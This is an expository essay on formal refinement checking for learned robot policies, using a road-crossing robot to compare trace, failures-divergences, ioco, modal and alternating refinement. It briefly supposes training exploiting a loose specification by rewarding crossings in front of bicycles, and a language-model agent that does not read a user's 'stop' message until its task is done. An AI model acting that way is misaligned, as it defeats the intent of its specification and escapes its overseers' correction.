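# Refinement checking as a test of whether a learned policy meets its specification

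## Transition systems, specifications and learned policies

Refinement is a relation between two descriptions of how a system behaves, one abstract and one more concrete. The concrete description refines the abstract one when it allows no behavior that the abstract one rules out. Computer scientists first used the idea to develop programs step by step, replacing a loose description with a tighter one and proving that each replacement was correct. Software testers later used it to generate test cases. They plant small faults in copies of a model, check which copies no longer refine the original, and turn each failure into a test.

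Many robots and software agents now choose actions using neural networks whose rules nobody wrote down. Such a network is a learned policy, and the people who deploy one would like the assurance that refinement offers for ordinary programs. What would a proof that a learned policy refines its specification establish, and when can anyone obtain one? Answering both questions requires a few concepts from the theory of reactive systems, which keep exchanging signals with their surroundings rather than computing a result and stopping.

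### States, steps and traces

Suppose a robot has to cross a road. At each moment its sensor reads "clear" or "occupied", and the robot answers "go" or "wait". The readings are inputs, because the surroundings determine them and the robot cannot refuse them. The answers are outputs, because the robot chooses them. The safety rule requires the robot to answer "wait" when the reading is "occupied" and allows either answer when it is "clear".

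A transition system expresses a rule like this mathematically, as states and labelled steps between them. Jöbstl (2014), in *Model-Based Mutation Testing with Constraint and SMT Solvers*, defines the version with inputs and outputs as a finite set of states, a set of input labels, a separate set of output labels, a start state q₀, and a transition relation of triples (q, a, q′), each meaning that the system can pass from q to q′ by the event a. An extra label marks internal steps, which nobody outside the system can observe.

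The rule for the crossing needs three states: q₀, in which the robot is ready for a reading; q_c, in which it has just read "clear"; and q_o, in which it has just read "occupied". Five transitions connect them:

(q₀, clear, q_c), (q₀, occupied, q_o), (q_c, go, q₀), (q_c, wait, q₀), (q_o, wait, q₀)

No step labelled "go" leaves q_o, and that one absence is the entire safety rule.

A trace is a sequence of observable events that a system can produce from its start state. Here ⟨clear, go, occupied, wait⟩ is a trace, but ⟨occupied, go⟩ is not. Each round of reading and answer can go in three ways, so ten rounds allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Checking the system by listing every trace is therefore impossible, but its three states and five transitions are easy to write down.

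The system just described is a specification, written S, which models all permitted behaviour. The implementation, written I, models the thing being judged. As Jöbstl puts it, a good specification lays down what to build and leaves open how to build it. Any formal notion of correctness must therefore be a one-way relation, in which the implementation need not show every behaviour that S permits. If the two had to behave identically, the rule for the crossing would wrongly reject every robot that always does the same thing on "clear".

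Three policies for the robot will serve as test cases.

| Reading | Specification permits | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | go or wait | go | wait | go |
| occupied | wait | wait | wait | wait, but go with probability 0.001 |

Policy A is the sensible one. Policy B never crosses at all. Policy C is A with a rare lapse.

### Safety and liveness

Policy B obeys the rule but is useless, so the rule must leave something out. The standard vocabulary for describing this gap comes from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

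A safety property requires, informally, that some bad thing never happens. The formal definition turns on the bad thing being beyond repair. If an execution σ violates a safety property P, then there is a finite point i by which the violation has already occurred, and no continuation β can mend it:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. Answering "go" to "occupied" fits this exactly. There is a moment at which the robot does it, and no amount of later caution takes it back.

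A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Its defining mark is that no finite beginning α ever makes the good thing impossible:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

"The robot eventually goes" is a liveness property. Policy B violates it, but watching B wait through a million readings doesn't prove the violation, because the robot might go at the next one. Adding a deadline, as in "The robot goes by the tenth clear reading", makes it a safety property. If the robot waits again at the tenth clear reading, it has violated the property, and no later action can undo that.

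Many everyday requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "Keep waiting until the road is clear, then cross" forbids going too early (safety) and demands going at some point (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of property need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, typically based on a quantity that shrinks as the system runs and cannot shrink forever. The specification of the robot's crossing contains only a safety property, so proving that the robot meets it does not help to prove that the robot gets across.

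### From a learned policy to a transition system

A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the system has observed. A learned policy is derived from data or from trial and error, and is usually a neural network with a very large number of numerical parameters. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey attempts to prove properties of such networks. They express each one as an attempt to show that the network, starting from any state in some set and operating within some environment, generates only behaviour that satisfies the specification. In one of their examples, which resembles the crossing, a robot in an office building must never enter the conference room while the room is busy.

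The phrase "within some environment" matters because Policy A alone is a function from two readings to two answers. It has no start state or next state, and it doesn't determine which reading follows a "go". It therefore has no traces until somebody adds a model of the road.

Parallel composition adds a component to a system. Stoelinga describes the operation in *An introduction to probabilistic automata* for two components of any kind. Each state of the combined system is a pair containing one state from each component. The components must take an event together if both have it in their vocabulary; if only one has it, that component moves and the other stays in its current state. For the crossing, the simplest model of the road has two states, empty and busy. It delivers "clear" when empty and "occupied" when busy, and it can switch states at any time.

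The choice of environment model can determine whether a policy passes. If the road had no busy state, a policy that always goes would pass, because it would never receive the input on which it misbehaves. The road above can also turn busy after the sensor has reported "clear" and before the robot moves. Policy A still satisfies S in that case, since S only constrains the response to the reading. But if the requirement were that the robot never enters a busy road, Policy A would fail, and the check could detect this only through the environment model.

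The state must also include memory. A more cautious robot might go only after two clear readings in a row. It would sometimes wait and sometimes go when the reading is "clear", so its action would no longer be a function of the current reading alone. Adding a counter with the values 0 and 1 to the state makes the action a function of the reading and the counter. The two states of the road and two values of the counter then make four combinations. Training methods also add memory to the state. One that Manganaris and colleagues describe stores the last n states inside the current one, so that a requirement about history becomes a requirement about the current state. For an agent built on a language model, the memory is the text accumulated so far, including instructions, the model's earlier output and the results of any tools it has used, and every different text is a different state.

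The implementation I consists of the policy, memory and environment together. Testing it requires only what Jöbstl calls a test hypothesis, the assumption that some formal model of the implementation exists, even if nobody knows what it is. A proof requires the model itself. For the network, the parameters and layout provide one, since they describe its function completely. This is more than a tester usually gets from industrial software whose internals are hidden. The environment is harder to model. Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption that a discrete model can faithfully represent a robot's environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases".

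### Three meanings of nondeterminism

Jöbstl defines a nondeterministic system as one that may produce different outputs for the same inputs. Automata theorists also use "deterministic" more narrowly, for a transition system in which each trace leads to at most one state. The specification of the crossing is deterministic in this narrower sense, although it leaves the answer to "clear" open. Jöbstl's definition covers at least three largely unrelated situations, each of which weakens a refinement check in a different way.

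The specification may leave a choice open on purpose. On "clear", S permits "go" and "wait" equally. Stoelinga calls this implementation freedom and counts it among the main reasons for putting nondeterminism into a model. This freedom makes a pass less informative. Policies A and B both pass, so someone who knows only that a policy passed can't tell which of the two it is. In the extreme case, the specification permits every behaviour, and any policy passes.

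Random sampling by the policy is different because its choices have probabilities, which are in principle known. Policy C draws its answer to "occupied" from a distribution that gives "go" a probability of 0.001. Language models commonly work this way. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program around it draws one. Strictly speaking, such a policy is probabilistic rather than nondeterministic, a distinction Stoelinga insists on. By the law of large numbers, Policy C will answer "go" to about one in a thousand "occupied" readings over a long run, whereas the choice that S leaves open on "clear" has no such frequency.

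One can turn a probabilistic policy into an ordinary transition system by dropping the probabilities and keeping every step whose probability is above zero, an operation Stoelinga defines precisely. Applied to Policy C, this keeps the step (q_o, go, q₀), so C fails. A policy that tossed a fair coin on every occupied reading would have the same step and fail in the same way. Both verdicts are correct, but they don't distinguish a policy that lapses on one in a thousand readings from one that lapses on one in two. Making that distinction requires a relation that keeps the probabilities.

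The reverse shortcut, replacing every open choice with a probability, is usually wrong. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011), lecture slides published with the PRISM verification tool, gives the scheduling of parallel components as an example of a choice that should not be assigned probabilities. How often the road is busy should not be assigned one either, unless someone has measured it. A model can also contain both random and open choices. Stoelinga's example is a communication channel that loses a message with a probability between 1/200 and 1/100, where the loss is random and the exact rate is left open because there isn't enough information to specify it.

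The last situation is variation that the model does not explain. Two processes may finish in a different order from one run to the next, or the same sum may round differently on two machines. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that in a common 64-bit format, rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums, and parallel hardware does not always add the terms in the same order.

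The effect on language models can be large. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so should be deterministic. They kept the prompts fixed and tested twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of requests processed together. With 16-bit arithmetic, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation on that test was zero, though small differences remained on other tests. Answers diverge when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities and their order changes between runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, after which the two answers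 diverged.

Users of a commercial service usually control none of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how serving software batches requests from many users, so the batch size, and therefore the order of the additions, depends on other users' requests. Engineers can get bit-identical outputs by writing special low-level code, though this has drawbacks.

Unexplained variation is harder for a refinement check to handle than an open specification or a known probability, because a correct proof can still be about a system that differs from the deployed one. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its verdicts hold for the network computed with exact real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs on a given machine. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. For the practical problem, they treat the deployed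 network's output as the set of all values that have a nonzero chance of occurring, and require the property to hold for each one. Suppose that Policy A is a network that computes one score for "go" and another for "wait" and picks the higher. A proof about the robot at the roadside would then have to show that "wait" scores higher on every occupied reading, under every order of addition the robot's chip might use.

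## What refinement requires and what it preserves

Computer scientists have defined refinement in several ways, which differ in what they count as behaviour. The simplest definition compares single steps. Let v stand for the values of a system's variables before a step and v′ for their values afterwards, and describe each system by a formula that is true of exactly the pairs (v, v′) it can produce. Jöbstl then defines relational refinement as an implication:

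S ⊑ I if and only if, for all v and v′, I(v, v′) ⇒ S(v, v′)

Her example is a drinks machine with one variable, bev, which is 1 for tea and 2 for coffee. The specification lets the machine deliver either drink, so its formula is bev′ = 1 ∨ bev′ = 2, where ∨ means "or". An implementation that only ever delivers tea has the formula bev′ = 1. Whenever that formula is true, the specification's formula is also true, so the tea machine refines the specification. But a machine that may deliver either drink does not refine a specification that demands tea, because bev′ = 2 satisfies the machine's formula and not the specification's.

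For the road crossing, let v be the reading and v′ the answer. Of the four possible pairs, S permits all but (occupied, go). Policy A produces (clear, go) and (occupied, wait), and policy B produces (clear, wait) and (occupied, wait), so both refine S. Policy C can also produce (occupied, go), so the implication fails for C even if that pair is rare.

The definition covers all values of v, including values that never arise when the system runs. Jöbstl's checker therefore works in two stages. A constraint solver first looks for a state in which the implementation can take a step that the specification forbids. A search from the start state then checks whether the system can reach that state, and if it can't, the implementation passes. The second stage matters for neural networks because a network produces an output for every input of the right format, including inputs that no sensor would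 deliver.

### Why equivalence is the wrong test

Programmers often check a new version of a program by running it next to the old one and looking for an input on which the outputs differ. This works for deterministic programs, but Jöbstl shows that it breaks down once the specification leaves a choice open. In her example the original system returns 1 or 2, and a mutant, a copy with a small deliberate change, returns 2 or 3. Write o for the original's output and m for the mutant's. The search for a difference is then

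(o = 1 ∨ o = 2) ∧ (m = 2 ∨ m = 3) ∧ m ≠ o

where ∧ means "and". It has three solutions: m = 2 with o = 1, m = 3 with o = 1, and m = 3 with o = 2. The first is a false alarm, since the original may return 2 as well. If one compares the original with itself in this way, the solver finds two "differences", 1 against 2 and 2 against 1, so the system would not even conform to itself.

The query for non-refinement uses a single variable for both outputs and negates the specification:

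(out = 2 ∨ out = 3) ∧ ¬(out = 1 ∨ out = 2)

The first query succeeds if the mutant's output differs from some output of the original. The second requires an output that differs from every output the original allows, and its only solution is out = 3, the real fault. Comparing a retrained policy with recordings of its predecessor has the same defect as the first query, since every new choice counts as a difference, even if the specification permits it.

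Negating the specification creates a difficulty of its own. Suppose S sets out to 1 and then adds 1, while I simply sets out to 2. Both always return 2. If the encoding calls S's intermediate value t and leaves it free, the query becomes

out = 2 ∧ ¬(t = 1 ∧ out = t + 1)

and the solver can satisfy it by choosing t = 2, a value that S never computes. Jöbstl's remedy is to put "there exists a t such that" inside the negation, so that a counterexample must rule out every value of t. The query then has no solution. A neural network has a great many intermediate values, but as the implementation it stands on the side without the negation, where leaving them free does no harm. The problem returns if the specification is itself a network, for instance a large one that a compressed copy is supposed to imitate.

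### Comparing whole runs

Relational refinement compares variables, so both systems must have the same ones. Jöbstl gives an example in which this makes the relation too strict. An action a sets the variable s to 1 in the original and to 2 in the mutant, and in both systems a can then repeat forever. An observer sees the same sequence of a's from both systems, but the mutant fails because the original never reaches s = 2. Most learned policies with a memory would fail for the same reason, since their memory holds numbers that don't appear in any specification.

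Trace refinement compares only observable events. It holds when every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification:

traces(I) ⊆ traces(S)

Implementations usually have some events that the specification leaves out, such as a signal from the network to a motor. *Verifying Correctness of Shared Channels in a Cooperatively Scheduled Process-Oriented Language* (2025) describes the standard remedy of hiding such events, which turns them into internal steps, before comparing the traces.

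The drinks machine takes a coin and then delivers tea or coffee, so its complete traces are ⟨coin, tea⟩ and ⟨coin, coffee⟩. If someone writing the specification forgets coffee and includes only ⟨coin, tea⟩, the machine fails, although nobody meant to forbid coffee. Trace refinement forbids whatever the specification omits, and Jöbstl concludes that specifications must be complete. If the robot's sensor could also report "fault" and S had no step for that reading, every robot with that sensor would fail at the first fault, whatever it did next.

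We can apply the definition to the three policies by connecting each one to a road that is always ready to deliver either reading. Each round of Policy A is then either "clear, go" or "occupied, wait". S permits both rounds, along with a third, so every trace of A is a trace of S. Every trace of Policy B is also a trace of S, because its rounds are "clear, wait" and "occupied, wait", which S permits. Policy C fails because its trace ⟨occupied, go⟩ is not a trace of S.

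### What carries over from the specification

The main reason to prove refinement is that safety properties of S become safety properties of I. The argument takes only a few lines. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, an execution that violates a safety property has done so beyond repair by some finite point. For a property of observable events, let Bad be the set of all finite traces that are already beyond repair. A system has the property exactly when none of its traces is in Bad. Now suppose that S has the property and that I refines S. Then

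traces(I) ∩ Bad ⊆ traces(S) ∩ Bad = ∅

so I has the property too. Since the argument works for any choice of Bad, one refinement proof covers every such property of S, including those that nobody has yet thought to write down.

Refinement is also transitive. If traces(I) ⊆ traces(M) and traces(M) ⊆ traces(S), then traces(I) ⊆ traces(S). Janssen and Tretmans (2019) point out in *Matching Implementations to Specifications* that transitivity makes stepwise development possible, from a high-level specification through more detailed designs to an implementation. For a learned policy, M could be a simplified model that allows everything the network does and perhaps more, but nothing that S forbids. Engineers would prove once that M refines S. After each round of retraining, they would only need to prove that the retrained network refines M.

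Model checking addresses the same problem without a full specification. The tool takes I and a single property, usually a logical formula such as "never go directly after occupied", and searches I's reachable states for a violation. For one safety property the two methods give the same verdict, because the finite traces outside Bad are the traces of a most permissive system for that property, and I refines this system exactly when I has the property. S must allow for every event that may legitimately occur, including events that a formula can ignore because they don't concern it. But checking I against S settles many properties at once, and S can serve as the starting point for further refinement. For a single rule as small as the one at the crossing, a formula is less work to write.

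### Matching states instead of listing traces

Since nobody can list every trace, the usual way to prove trace inclusion is simulation, a step-by-step matching of the implementation's states to the specification's. A relation R between the two sets of states is a simulation if it meets two conditions:

- R pairs the start state of I with the start state of S.
- Whenever R pairs p with q and I can move from p to p′ by an event a, S can move from q to some q′ by the same event, and R pairs p′ with q′.

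If the step in I is internal, S may stay in its current state. When such a relation exists, S can match any trace of I, one event at a time, so trace inclusion holds. Relational refinement resembles a simulation in which each state may match only itself, which is why the mutant that reached s = 2 failed.

The matching for Policy A pairs every state in which the robot awaits a reading with q₀, every state in which it has just read "clear" with q_c, and every state in which it has just read "occupied" with q_o. S can match each of the policy's steps. For Policy C, the matching fails at the last pair because the robot can go and q_o has no such step. The same matching works for a network with a large memory. Every memory state that follows an "occupied" reading is paired with q_o, and we then need to prove only the single-step claim that the network outputs "wait" in all of those states.

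Simulation can fail even when trace inclusion holds. Tretmans (1999), in *Conformance Testing with Labelled Transition Systems*, describes two candy machines. One accepts a shilling and then offers both liquorice and chocolate. The other chooses which of the two sweets to offer when it accepts the shilling. Their traces are identical, but if the second machine is the specification, none of its states after the shilling can match the first machine's state, because each offers only one sweet. Jöbstl warns that such state-by-state relations may reject an implementation because of these internal choices. The problem does not arise when each trace of S leads to only one state, as it does at the crossing, because there is only one state to match.

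### Policies that do nothing

Policy B passes all of these checks but never crosses the road. "The robot eventually goes" is a liveness property, so its set Bad is empty and comparing finite traces cannot expose a violation. A system that produces no events refines every specification, since its only trace is the empty one, which every system has.

Trace refinement also accepts policies that never answer. After its first reading, Policy D crashes and Policy E computes forever. Their only traces are ⟨⟩, ⟨clear⟩ and ⟨occupied⟩, which are all traces of S, so both policies pass. They also leave the robot standing at the kerb, but unlike Policy B, they never complete a round.

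Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a mathematical language for systems that interact through shared events, has stronger forms of refinement that detect such faults. The first adds information about what a system may refuse to do. A failure is a pair (σ, X), meaning that after the trace σ the system can reach a stable state in which none of the events in the set X is possible. A state is stable if no internal step is available there. Cavalcanti, Hierons and Nogueira (2020), in *Inputs and outputs in CSP*, call a failure "a record of a failed experiment": the surroundings offered the events in X, and the system got stuck. Stable-failures refinement requires both

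traces(I) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(I) ⊆ failures(S)

Policy D has the failure (⟨clear⟩, {go, wait}), because after the reading it will neither go nor wait. S has no such failure, so D fails the check. Unfortunately, Policy A fails too, because it always goes after "clear" and so has the failure (⟨clear⟩, {wait}). In state q_c, S is ready for either event and can refuse neither. As Cavalcanti and colleagues explain, the standard CSP relations do not distinguish inputs from outputs. Every event is something that the system and its surroundings do together. The two steps leaving q_c therefore require the robot to let its surroundings choose between "go" and "wait". A robot should decide for itself whether to cross, unlike the candy machine, whose customer wants to make the choice.

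The remedy is to rewrite the specification. After "clear", the new version takes one of two internal steps, one to a state that offers only "go" and the other to a state that offers only "wait". Its traces are the same as before. It can now refuse either "go" or "wait", but not both at once. Policies A and B pass, and D still fails.

Failures refinement can therefore force the robot to answer, but it accepts Policy B's answer, "wait", for as long as the specification permits it. Someone who wants the robot to cross has to write a deadline into S, such as the tenth clear reading. Trace refinement would then reject B for answering "wait" more times than S allows. Trace refinement would still accept D, which never answers, so enforcing the deadline also requires checking refusals.

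Policy E slips past this check too. Once it has a reading, it never reaches a stable state, so there is no failure to record. CSP calls endless internal activity divergence, and failures-divergences refinement keeps a list of the traces after which it can happen:

failures(I) ⊆ failures(S) and divergences(I) ⊆ divergences(S)

Policy E diverges after ⟨clear⟩ and S does not, so E fails. A language-model agent would fail in the same way if it could call tools in an endless loop and its formal model represented those calls as hidden internal steps.

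*Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* (2019) explains that CSP treats a diverging system as chaotic and adds every possible refusal to its failures from the diverging trace on. If S can diverge after some trace, nothing that I does after that trace can make it fail the check. A divergence in the environment model, however, can make a good policy fail the check. Suppose the road can switch between empty and busy at any time and the model hides these switches. The road could then switch forever without delivering a reading, so the combined system diverges before the robot has done anything. The modeller has to rule this out before using the check to assess the policy.

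*Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) adds the same two checks to Event-B, a method for building systems by successive refinement. The check on failures keeps a refined system from getting stuck too early, and the check on divergences keeps a finite run from becoming infinite.

### Input-output conformance

Software testers have their own relation, input-output conformance (ioco), which treats inputs and outputs differently from the start. A state is quiescent if the system can produce no output and take no internal step there until it receives an input. The theory treats quiescence as an extra output, written δ. A suspension trace is a trace that may include δ, and out(X after σ) is the set of outputs, including δ, that system X may produce after σ. Then

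I ioco S if and only if, for every suspension trace σ of S, out(I after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ)

The original five-step specification of the crossing applies here unchanged. After ⟨clear⟩ it allows the outputs {go, wait}. Policy A produces {go} and Policy B produces {wait}, so both conform. Policy D produces {δ}, which the specification does not allow. After ⟨occupied⟩ the specification allows only {wait}, but Policy C can produce {go, wait}, so it does not conform.

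Jöbstl lists the assumptions behind ioco. The implementation must accept every input in every state (input-enabledness). Neither system may diverge, so the theory does not cover Policy E. Testers must be able to observe quiescence, which they do in practice by waiting for a time limit to pass. A nondeterministic implementation must eventually show all its possible behaviours if testers run it often enough. This last assumption is hard for a learned policy to meet, because a lapse with a probability of one in a billion may not show up in any practical number of runs.

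| Policy | Traces | Stable failures | Failures-divergences | ioco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: goes when clear | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B: always waits | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| C: rarely goes when occupied | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| D: crashes after a reading | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| E: computes forever after a reading | pass | pass | fail | outside the theory |

The two columns for failures use the rewritten specification.

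Ioco also has a state-by-state counterpart, alternating simulation, in which the specification must match each output of the implementation and the implementation must match each input of the specification. Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019) note in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* that the two relations coincide for deterministic systems. *Logical characterisations, rule formats and compositionality for input-output conformance simulation* (2024) contains a similar result for another simulation-style relation. That relation always implies ioco, and the two coincide when the implementation is input-enabled and the specification is deterministic.

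### When refinement implies ioco

Jöbstl reports a proof by Weiglhofer and Aichernig that refinement implies ioco, within a theory that defines both relations by logical formulas. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a drinks machine delivers coffee for a coin, as specified, but also has a tea button that the specification omits. The machine conforms under ioco, which examines only the traces of the specification and allows any response to unspecified inputs. It fails trace refinement because no trace of the specification includes pressing that button.

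Refinement and ioco usually agreed in one of Jöbstl's experiments, which compared 255 mutants of a car alarm model with the original. Refinement failed for 176 of the mutants, and her tool then found an ioco violation in 166 of those. In the other ten, the tool found no wrong output following from the difference.

Whether refinement implies ioco depends on what the refinement relation records. Jöbstl's refinement check ignores quiescence. In one of her examples, the original performs a and then b, and the mutant has b disabled. The mutant passes the refinement check because it adds no behaviour, but it fails ioco because, like Policy D, it produces no output where b is due.

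Recording refusals, as CSP does, is still not enough to guarantee ioco conformance in general. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, van Spaendonck and Willemse (2023) construct an implementation that refines its specification in the stable-failures sense but fails ioco. After an input, a silence and a second input, the specification allows only the output y, but the implementation produces z. The specification allows z after two inputs only on a branch where the system could have produced an output between them, and the silence rules out that branch. A failure records refusals only at the end of a trace, so it cannot connect an earlier silence with a later output. To make that connection, Cavalcanti and colleagues use a relation that records refusals throughout the trace. They prove that it is stronger than ioco in general and equivalent to it for input-enabled systems.

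A robot like the one at the crossing may not need the stronger relation. Van Spaendonck and Willemse show that the conflict cannot arise when the specification accepts inputs only in quiescent states. Observing silence then adds no information, because any state that can accept the next input is already silent. The crossing specification has this form, since it takes a new reading only after the robot has answered the previous one. Many control loops read, compute and answer in the same way.

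Replacing refinement with ioco complicates stepwise proofs. Janssen and Tretmans show that ioco is neither reflexive nor transitive, because implementations must accept every input and specifications need not. The network I can therefore conform to a simplified model M, and M to the specification S, without I conforming to S. They also show that if M is input-enabled as well, then I ioco M and M ioco S together imply I ioco S. To use this result, an engineer would have to make M accept every reading in every state, including readings that arrive while the robot is still computing its answer.

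## When the specification leaves choices open

Adding a step to a specification never removes a trace. If S′ is S with some extra steps, and I refines S, then

traces(I) ⊆ traces(S) ⊆ traces(S′)

so I refines S′ as well. Every added choice therefore makes trace refinement easier to satisfy. To see how quickly a pass loses its meaning, we can loosen the rule for the crossing one step at a time. A policy without memory or randomness gives one of two answers to each of two readings, so only four such policies exist: A, which goes only on "clear"; B, which always waits; one that always goes; and one that goes only on "occupied".

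| Specification | What it allows | Which of the four pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | "go" on clear, "wait" on occupied | A |
| Original S | also "wait" on clear | A and B |
| Looser | also "go" on occupied | all four |
| Loosest | any event, in any order | all four, and every other robot |

The last specification drops even the third's requirement that the robot take a reading before each answer. *On the specification of modal systems* (Aceto, Fábregas and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a single state with an optional loop for every event, which every system with the same events refines. The only formulas it satisfies are tautologies, so we learn nothing about a policy when it passes.

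Nobody would write that specification on purpose, but an author can come close to it by mistake. The author deliberately included the step in S that allows "wait" on "clear". Suppose engineers later replace the reading "occupied" with two readings, "car" and "bicycle", and the author fills in the lines for "bicycle" by copying those for "clear". The specification now lets the robot go when a bicycle is coming. Each of these permissions is a triple in the transition relation, and nothing in the triple records why it is there, so a refinement check can't distinguish the deliberate one from the mistake. A programmer working from the specification might notice the mistake and ask about it. Training selects whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so if quick crossings earn reward, it will tend to favour going in front of bicycles.

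### Marking steps as required

One remedy is to record more about each step. A modal transition system has two kinds of step: "may" steps, which are allowed, and "must" steps, which are required. Every must step is also a may step. As Aceto and colleagues define it, I refines S if some relation R pairs their start states and meets two conditions whenever it pairs a state q of S with a state p of I:

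- If S has a must step from q to q′ by an event a, then I has a must step from p to some p′ by a, and R pairs q′ with p′.
- If I has a may step from p to p′ by an event a, then S has a may step from q to some q′ by a, and R pairs q′ with p′.

The second condition is ordinary simulation. The first works in the opposite direction and requires the implementation to match the specification. An ordinary transition system, such as a finished policy in its environment, is the special case in which all steps are must steps.

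Suppose the author marks every step of the crossing specification as must except "wait" after a "clear" reading, which stays optional. Policy A passes. Policy B fails because it has no step to match the required "go", and Policy D, which crashes after a reading, fails for the same reason. Policy C still fails because it can "go" after an "occupied" reading.

A must step requires the robot to be able to go, but doesn't require it to actually go. A robot that can either go or wait at every "clear" reading has the required step, so it passes even if it waits forever. Marking both answers as must would be too strong, since Policy A never waits on "clear" and would fail. A specification author who only wants the robot to give some answer needs to require at least one of "go" and "wait". *Modal Interface Automata* (Lüttgen and Vogler, 2013) includes such disjunctive must steps in its theory.

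Modal refinement preserves not only prohibitions but every formula of a logic with two operators, one for what holds after every allowed step on an event and one for what holds after some required step. If S guarantees that "the robot is able to go on clear", a proof that I refines S therefore shows that I guarantees it too. However, *Non-reducible Modal Transition Systems* (2023) points out that modal refinement is incomplete, meaning that it can fail between two specifications even if every implementation of one is an implementation of the other. In stepwise development, an engineer could run into this when comparing S with an intermediate model M that still has optional steps.

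Modal marks catch policies that do too little, but they don't help with the bicycle, because the mistaken "go" is a may step like any other. Someone has to find that mistake by reading the specification or checking it against a separate rule such as "never go directly after bicycle".

### Inputs the specification never mentions

As the drinks machine with the extra tea button showed, trace refinement rejects a system that accepts an unspecified input, while ioco allows any response to that input and any behaviour for the rest of the run. If S omits the reading "fault", a robot could go after a fault and at every later reading, occupied or not, and still conform under ioco.

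Jöbstl counts this tolerance among the main advantages of ioco, since engineers often cannot describe a complex system in one model and prefer several partial ones. The tolerance is dangerous in a safety certificate, and the remedy is to include the missing input in the specification. Jöbstl describes angelic completion, which adds loops to an implementation so that it accepts and ignores unknown inputs. A specification writer could add the same loops for "fault" to every state of S. The robot would then have to stay silent after a fault until the next reading, and answer a later "occupied" with "wait". These loops add traces to S but make ioco stricter, so the rule that extra steps only loosen a specification holds for trace refinement but not for ioco.

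Nondeterminism can make it unclear whether a specification covers an input. Janssen and colleagues give an example in which the specification may be in either of two states after an input a, and only one of them accepts a second a. Under ioco, the second a counts as specified, and the implementation may then produce only the outputs allowed on that branch. Under uioco, a weaker relation, the second a counts as unspecified because the specification might be in the state that doesn't accept it, so any output is allowed afterwards. Janssen and colleagues consider ioco too strong for realistic testing. For safety, ioco seems the better default, though the specification's writer can avoid the choice by ensuring that all states reachable by the same trace accept the same inputs.

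### Choices that belong to the environment

Trace inclusion lets an implementation produce fewer outputs or accept fewer inputs than the specification. Producing fewer outputs doesn't compromise safety, but accepting fewer inputs can be dangerous. Policy F behaves like A except that it accepts only "clear" readings. Its traces repeat "clear, go", and all of them are traces of S, so F refines S. In the combined model, the road can deliver "occupied" only if the robot takes part in the event, so the dangerous reading never occurs. On a real road, the car comes whether or not the robot accepts the reading. A language-model agent that doesn't read a user's "stop" message until it has finished its task has the same defect.

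*Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues) describes the problem as a component achieving refinement by constraining its environment. *Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces* (Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2002) states the principle that should replace plain inclusion: the refined component accepts at least the specified inputs and, given those inputs, produces at most the specified outputs. It can then replace the original in any design without creating an incompatibility, whereas under trace inclusion the substitution can produce a deadlock.

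Alternating simulation makes this precise as a game. An antagonist tries to show that refinement fails, and a protagonist tries to keep I and S in step. For the crossing, each round has four moves:

1. The antagonist chooses a move for the robot in I.
2. The protagonist chooses a move for the robot in S.
3. The antagonist chooses how the environment responds in S.
4. The protagonist chooses how the environment responds in I, so that the two systems again look the same from outside.

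Refinement holds if the protagonist can continue forever. The protagonist loses with Policy F because the antagonist can deliver "occupied" in S and the environment has no matching move in I.

When inputs and outputs are separate events, the game reduces to two conditions. Lüttgen and Vogler state them for every pair of related states, p in I and q in S. If S accepts an input at q, I must accept it at p. If I produces an output or takes an internal step at p, S must be able to match it from q, possibly after taking internal steps. In both cases, the resulting states must also be related.

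Now let Policy G behave like A but also accept "fault", which it ignores. The two relations disagree about both robots.

| Policy | Trace inclusion | Alternating simulation |
|---|---|---|
| F: accepts only "clear" | pass | fail |
| G: also accepts "fault" | fail | pass |

Alternating simulation clearly gives a better verdict on F. Its verdict on G is also better, but only because G happens to ignore the fault. Like ioco, alternating simulation places no limit on what a robot does after an input that S doesn't accept.

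Alternating simulation can also pass a component that never produces an output. Lüttgen and Vogler define one, called BlackHole, that accepts every input and refines every interface with the same inputs and outputs. Policy D passes too, since under S no second reading arrives until the robot has answered the first. The remedy is again to require some outputs. Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski, in *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories*, show that interface automata, the models this form of alternating simulation works on, correspond to a subset of modal transition systems, and that the two refinement relations coincide there. Roughly, readings become must steps and answers become may steps. Making an answer a must step then rules out the silent robot.

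### The refinement paradox

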